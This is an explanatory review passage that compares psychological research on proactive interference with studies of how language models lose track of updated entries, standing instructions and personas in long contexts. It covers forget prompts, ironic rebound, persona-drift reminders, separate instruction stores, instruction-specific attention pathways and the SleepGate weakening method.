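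Directed forgetting can also work within seconds. In *Memory Control*, a dissertation that includes experiments published with Patricia Reuter-Lorenz, Festini (2014) had 30 people study two short lists and then told them which one to forget. People are normally slower to reject a word if they saw it on the previous trial. This delay virtually disappeared for words from lists they had been told to forget.

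Festini notes that Berman and colleagues gave people a general instruction at the start of an experiment to ignore each set of words once its trial was over, but interference stayed the same.

*Unable to Forget* tested similar instructions on models. Partway through the stream of updates, Wang and Sun inserted a sentence such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art". At 100 updates per key, this raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and it made GPT-4.1 mini less accurate. Telling models to pay close attention to the updates that followed was also ineffective, but that prompt is closer to the general warning, which didn't help people either.

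A model that followed the instruction to forget should have improved far more. In some tests, the instruction came 120 updates before the end. With 46 keys, that leaves an average of 2.6 entries per key, about as few as in the easiest version of the test, where many models got everything right. The model would have discarded the right answer for only about three of the 46 keys, because by chance about 7% of them would have no entry among the last 120.

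The instruction also shifted where the errors fell. When Wang and Sun gave it for only some keys, wrong answers for those keys clustered around entries just before the instruction, possibly because the instruction names the key. A later query for "visual art" would then match the instruction, which sits next to outdated entries. An instruction that said only "forget everything above" would test this, because it names no key.

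Another prompt asked models to work out which part of the text mattered before answering. They correctly said that the answers were at the very end, but they were no more accurate than without the prompt. This failure to act on a correct analysis resembles goal neglect, although knowing roughly where 46 answers are is not enough to find each of them.

Part of the human benefit may have no counterpart in a model. People can silently rehearse old words while they learn new ones, and an instruction to forget gives them a reason to stop. According to Kliegl and Bäuml, stopping rehearsal can't explain all the evidence, because people recognise the forgotten words as easily as before. Robert Bjork and colleagues therefore proposed that the instruction blocks people's access to the old list. A model doesn't rehearse, and the instruction comes too late to change how the model has represented the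 old entries. It can only change how the model uses them when processing later text.

### Naming what to ignore

Telling someone to ignore something also reminds them of it. In an experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, people told not to think of a white bear found it hard to keep it out of their minds. Psychologists call this effect ironic rebound.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for the same effect in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. They told each model not to mention a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured how likely the model was to produce the forbidden word next. In most of the models, the word was more likely soon after the ban than after the longest texts. The effect was strongest when the text in between was about the same topic. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

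This doesn't establish that the ban backfired, because any recently mentioned word is more likely to come up again. A better comparison is a prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it, which Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) included in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe a scene, such as an arctic landscape, and either told it to include a white bear, told it not to mention one, or added no instruction.

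A probe trained to detect the concept gave an average score of 0.79 for prompts that forbade it, 0.76 for prompts that requested it, and 0.16 for prompts that didn't mention it. These scores come from the first layer, where the ban had its largest effect on scores averaged over all tokens. Those tokens include the forbidden word itself, so a high score is expected. At the last token, the ban's effect peaked in an early layer and then faded. Across layers and models, the concept was usually easiest to detect when the prompt requested it, so the models didn't show full ironic rebound.

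The model used the word in 48% of replies when asked to, in 10% when the prompt didn't mention it, and in none when the prompt forbade it. But Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded replies that broke the ban from their analyses of forbidden concepts, and if they did the same here, the last figure would be zero by design. Replies that avoided the word were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than replies to prompts that didn't mention it. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

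A model can therefore avoid a word while still representing it, which makes the failure of the "forget" prompts less surprising. Avoiding a word is also easier, because "Do not mention a white bear" specifies exactly what to leave out, while "Forget all the previous updates to visual art" gives only the key, which is also the cue for the right answer.

### A change of material or a fresh start

Interference builds up when people learn several lists of the same kind in a row. Wickens (1970) showed that recall recovers when the next list comes from a different category, an effect called release from proactive interference. The recovery can be incomplete. Festini describes an experiment by Atkins and colleagues in which 18 people remembered sets of either fruits or countries. Changing the category reduced interference from the previous set but did not eliminate it.

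*Unable to Forget* comes closest to testing Wickens's effect with a prompt stating that the text stream ends here and a new session begins next. The prompt hardly helped, but the updates after it had the same keys and came from the same categories as before. A closer test would change the material itself, for example by switching from words to numbers for the last few updates.

If a key has 100 entries and the latest entry's attention score is 4 higher than each of the others, the cue-overload formula gives the latest entry a 36% chance of being the answer. If a change of material raised that lead to 6, the chance would be 80%.

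A more drastic option is to start a new conversation and copy in only what the model needs. Laban and Hayashi came close to testing this when they gave GPT-4o complete instructions, either on their own or after a piecemeal conversation. Arike and colleagues also came close when they deleted an agent's history. Removing the history helped in both cases, but the researchers already knew what the model would need.

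Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a partial fresh start in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, discarding a model's past replies but keeping its instruction in the input. The model, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, had to follow a standing instruction, such as beginning every reply with the letter "o", while the user asked about other things. Its adherence score was 6.63 when it could see all its past replies and 7.89 when they were discarded. This is evidence that a model's own replies interfere with an instruction, though removing them also shortened the input.

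Discarding history can also make answers much worse. In a test with conversations of more than 60 turns, the original model's answers scored 6.32 out of 10 with the full history and 5.03 with only the last five turns. Discarding history works best when the next task doesn't depend on earlier ones.

### A question between two lists

Testing people on old material can help them learn new material, which psychologists call the forward testing effect. Szpunar, McDermott and Roediger (2008) showed that such tests protect against a build-up of proactive interference. In a later experiment, Bäuml and Kliegl had 30 students learn two lists before the target list. After each of the first two, the students either recalled the words or saw them again. They recalled 72.8% of the target list after recalling the earlier lists and 58.9% after seeing them again. With no earlier lists, they recalled 71.1%.

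Psychologists disagree about why this works. The tests may help people keep the lists apart in memory, or they may restore people's attention to new words. As with the instruction to forget, people recalled the target list faster, which suggests that they were searching through fewer old words.

The only one of Wang and Sun's five prompts that helped substantially also puts a question between old and new material. They inserted three things into the stream 120 updates before the end:

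- a user's question asking for the current entry for every key
- an assistant's reply with made-up answers
- a new user message that introduced the remaining updates and asked for the most current entries.

This raised accuracy in every model tested. With 150 updates per key, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well as it normally did with 30 to 45. But accuracy still fell as the number of updates grew. A model that ignored everything before the insertion would have had only about three entries per key left, so the old entries must have had some influence.

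Wang and Sun compare the effect to gating, the process by which people keep outdated information out of working memory. The prompt also resembles a test between lists, though they don't make that comparison. But the students had to recall the old words themselves, while the model recalled nothing because Wang and Sun had written its reply and invented the answers. If retrieval helps people, the prompt must work in some other way.

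The new message may be what helped, since a boundary between messages made a large difference in Laddha and colleagues' tests of conflicting instructions. The notice of a new session was part of the same message as the old updates, so it created no such boundary. Three variations would help to find the cause:

- start a new user message without a question or reply
- put the question and reply in the stream as plain text, without role markers
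- replace the invented answers with correct ones.

Correct answers would also make the prompt more useful, because the model could start from an accurate list. Entries for keys that are not updated later would stay correct.

The human evidence is also less clear when the new material shares a cue with the old, as it does in the stream of updates. Finn and Roediger (2013) had people learn a name for each face and then a profession. Testing people on the name just before they saw the profession made the profession harder to learn. Davis and Chan (2015) suggest that people spent some of the time meant for the profession on the name. That explanation wouldn't apply to a model, which doesn't have to divide its study time.

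### Reminders

Reminders of old material sometimes help people. If someone learning the pair house–lease notices that "house" used to go with "rent", they may remember both words and their order. Kliegl and Bäuml report that this can prevent interference and even make recall better than for pairs whose cue never changed. Reminding a model of outdated material is riskier, as Guo and colleagues found with old preferences, so researchers have mostly tested reminders of the instruction that still applies.

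*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several such reminders. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played a student with ADHD who was telling a friend about the school day. The researchers ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. After every four turns, four models rated the student's ADHD symptoms in those turns on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

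Each reminder was a message included in the student model's context only for its next reply. Some conversations had reminders after turns 8, 16 and 24. In others, the software sent one whenever the rating had moved more than about 4.3 points from its starting level.

| Reminder | Final rating | Reduction in the rate of decline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.6 | |
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
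| The full persona description | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
| A new instruction about the behaviours that had changed | 18.9 | 87% |

The timing of the reminders made no clear difference overall. Reminders triggered by the ratings were meant to come only when needed, but the ratings fluctuated so much that these conversations usually had four or five reminders, compared with three on the fixed schedule. Triggered reminders also come only after the model has drifted, whereas scheduled ones can come earlier.

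The results probably overstate how well the last type of reminder works. Another model wrote it using the student's current rating on each of the 18 symptoms, with the starting rating as a target. The researchers then judged success with the same ratings. A reminder that tells a model which scores to raise or lower should do well on those scores, even if the student doesn't become more convincing in other ways. Ratings by people who didn't use the symptom scale would be a fairer test.

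The effects also seem to wear off quickly. With the fixed schedule, repeating the full description raised the average rating by 0.8 points over the next four turns, while the rating fell by 5.2 points over each stretch without a reminder. These averages exaggerate the contrast because the stretches without a reminder include the start of the conversation, when ratings fell in every condition. The final rating also came soon after a possible reminder, so it may overstate how well the model had maintained the persona.

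The two-sentence reminder slowed the decline by about a quarter, even though it repeated none of the persona description and only pointed the model back to the system prompt. The description must therefore still have been usable. Repeating the full description slowed the decline more, which suggests that the model also had some trouble finding or applying the original. Earlier work that Leins and colleagues cite found that models still describe their persona consistently when asked, even as their behaviour in conversation changes. This finding and the effect of the short reminder both fit goal neglect better than a loss of the instruction.

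No reminder stopped the drift completely. Kruthof's checkpoints, which had models review their research brief partway through, helped some models much more than others.

### Storing instructions separately

The main idea of Hong and colleagues' method is to put an instruction at the start of every input instead of repeating it now and then. A small model checks each user message for an instruction that applies to all later replies, such as a word limit. If it finds one, the software saves the message in a separate store and puts the store's contents first in every later input.

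For the rest of the conversation, the method scores each exchange by how closely the assistant's reply matches the new question. It includes close matches in full. For weaker matches, it keeps the user's words but compresses the reply into eight vectors. It leaves out the remaining exchanges but keeps them available for later questions.

Hong and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter:

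| Version | Adherence to the standing instruction |
| --- | --- |
| Original model with the full history | 5.76 |
| Compressed replies only | 7.37 |
| Compression and selection, without the separate store | 1.95 |
| Full method | 8.18 |

When history was selected by topic, the model almost stopped following instructions unless it also had the store. An instruction to begin every reply with "o" is unrelated to a question about sport, so a search for text related to the question leaves it out. A developer who adds such a search to save space could therefore lose the instructions that apply to every topic.

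The method also helped when instructions arrived in pieces. On one of Laban and Hayashi's tasks, the original model got 63% of answers exactly right when given the full instruction at once, but 5% when the instruction was split over several turns. With the new method, it got 51% right with the split instruction. In conversations of more than 60 turns, the method cut the average response time from 27 to 9 seconds.

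Its weak point is the small model that recognises instructions. In a test with 418 inputs, this model found 89% of the standing instructions, but only 62% of the messages it selected were standing instructions. Missing an instruction does more harm than storing an ordinary message by mistake. Adherence fell to about 2.0 when the researchers left every standing instruction out of the store, but only to about 7.7 when they added one ordinary message.

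The store could also create its own interference, because its update rule adds new instructions but never removes old ones. If a user asks for French and later for English, both requests will appear at the start of every input. The model might still follow the later one because of its position, but Canaverde and colleagues' conversations, in which constraints are replaced, would be a harder test of the store than conversations whose instructions never change.

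### Marking sources inside the model

People confuse two sources less often when the sources are easier to tell apart, as Johnson, Foley and Leach found with heard and imagined voices. The equivalent for a model would be a clearer difference between instructions and other text.

The usual role markers appear only at the start and end of a message, and Ye and colleagues found that writing style influenced how models represent a speaker more than these markers did. Developers could build the distinction between instructions and other text into the processing of every token. Leins and colleagues describe one such method, Instruction-Guided Attention (Robinette and colleagues, 2026), which gives the two kinds of text separate attention pathways. Robinette and colleagues compared it with repeated instructions, summaries and other prompts in long inputs, and compliance improved by up to 79%.

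Separate pathways could prevent attention dilution. If instructions had their own softmax, adding more conversation wouldn't reduce the attention they receive. Li and colleagues' method has a similar aim and raises attention to the system prompt.

Even with separation, two instructions in the same pathway could still compete. The software would also have to put each piece of text in the right pathway, and when a user pastes a web page into a message, any hidden commands in the page are marked as coming from the user. A model might also learn to ignore the marks if the style of the text always matched its source in training. Hierarchy training would still be necessary, with examples in which text from a tool reads like a user's message.

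These methods also require access to the model's internals, and usually retraining, so they are mainly an option for developers and people who run open models.

### Weakening outdated entries

A mark could also show that an entry is out of date. Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, proposes a method called SleepGate, inspired by research suggesting that sleep weakens some connections in the brain, strengthens important memories and reduces interference between related ones. The method looks for entries that later ones seem to replace. A small network then gives each stored token a retention score r between 0 and 1, and the model uses it to change the attention weights:

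$$w_j \propto e^{z_j}\, r_j^{5}$$

If r is 1, nothing changes. If r is 0.5, the token's weight is divided by 32 before the weights are scaled to add up to one. In the blood pressure example, giving the two older readings an r of 0.5 would raise the evening reading's weight from 0.58 to 0.98. Gong's experiment similarly reduced the influence of distractors, but Gong had to know which letter was the target, whereas Xie's network learns which entries to weaken.

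Xie tested the method on a four-layer transformer with 793,000 parameters, about a ten-thousandth the size of Llama 3.1 8B. The input contained updates to a single key.

| Updates | With SleepGate | Ordinary attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 82.5% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 2.0% |
| 15 | 73.5% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 30.5% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 16.5% | 2.5% |

In the first row, which has a single update, there is no old entry to confuse with the right one, but the ordinary model still failed 92% of the time. It had apparently not learned the basic recall task, so the comparison isn't mainly about interference. SleepGate's training directly rewarded recall of current entries and included labels for outdated ones. The ordinary model trained for the same number of rounds, but only on predicting the next token. A fair comparison would first train both models to recall a single entry reliably.

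SleepGate's performance also declined, and at 30 updates it gave an outdated entry 62% of the time. Xie suggests that many weakened entries can together outweigh the right one, even with a retention score of 0.01 each. But the formula divides the weight of an entry with that score by ten billion, so this could happen only if the old entries started with far higher attention scores. With a retention score of 0.5 each, however, 29 old entries would together have about 90% of the target's weight if all the attention scores were equal. The network was therefore probably failing to recognise many entries as outdated, which is Xie's other explanation. It had also seen sequences of 30 updates only towards the end of training.

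SleepGate can make old entries unusable in practice, even though it doesn't delete them. A doctor who asks for the patient's first blood pressure reading needs an entry that SleepGate would have weakened. To answer, the model would have to recalculate the retention scores for each question or keep an unweakened copy of the history.

### Results and costs

The human and model results below come from different tasks, so their sizes aren't comparable.

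| Remedy | Result in people | Result in models | Main cost or risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to forget | 67.7% of the newest list recalled, compared with 41.3% | Gain of less than 10 points at 100 updates | Errors gather near the instruction |
| Change of material or context | A new category reduces interference | A "new session" notice hardly helps; GPT-4o scored 91% on a message alone and 77% after a conversation | A fresh start loses any history that nobody copies over |
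| Test between lists | 72.8% recalled after tests, 58.9% after seeing the words again | Accuracy at 150 updates equal to the usual level at 30–45 | Earlier entries lose influence even if they are still current |
| Reminders | Noticing that a pair has changed can prevent interference | Drift 22–38% slower with fixed reminders, 87% slower with specific ones | Extra text, and repeated ratings for specific reminders |
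| Separate store for instructions | No close equivalent | Adherence up from 5.76 to 8.18 | Misses about one instruction in ten and keeps replaced ones |
| Clearer source cues | 89% of sources correct with distinct voices, 62% with similar ones | Compliance up to 79% better in tests that included separate attention pathways | Requires changes inside the model |
| Sleep-inspired weakening of old entries | Sleep reduces interference between memories | 97.0% correct at 10 updates and 16.5% at 30, in a very small model | Old entries become hard to recall when a question needs them |
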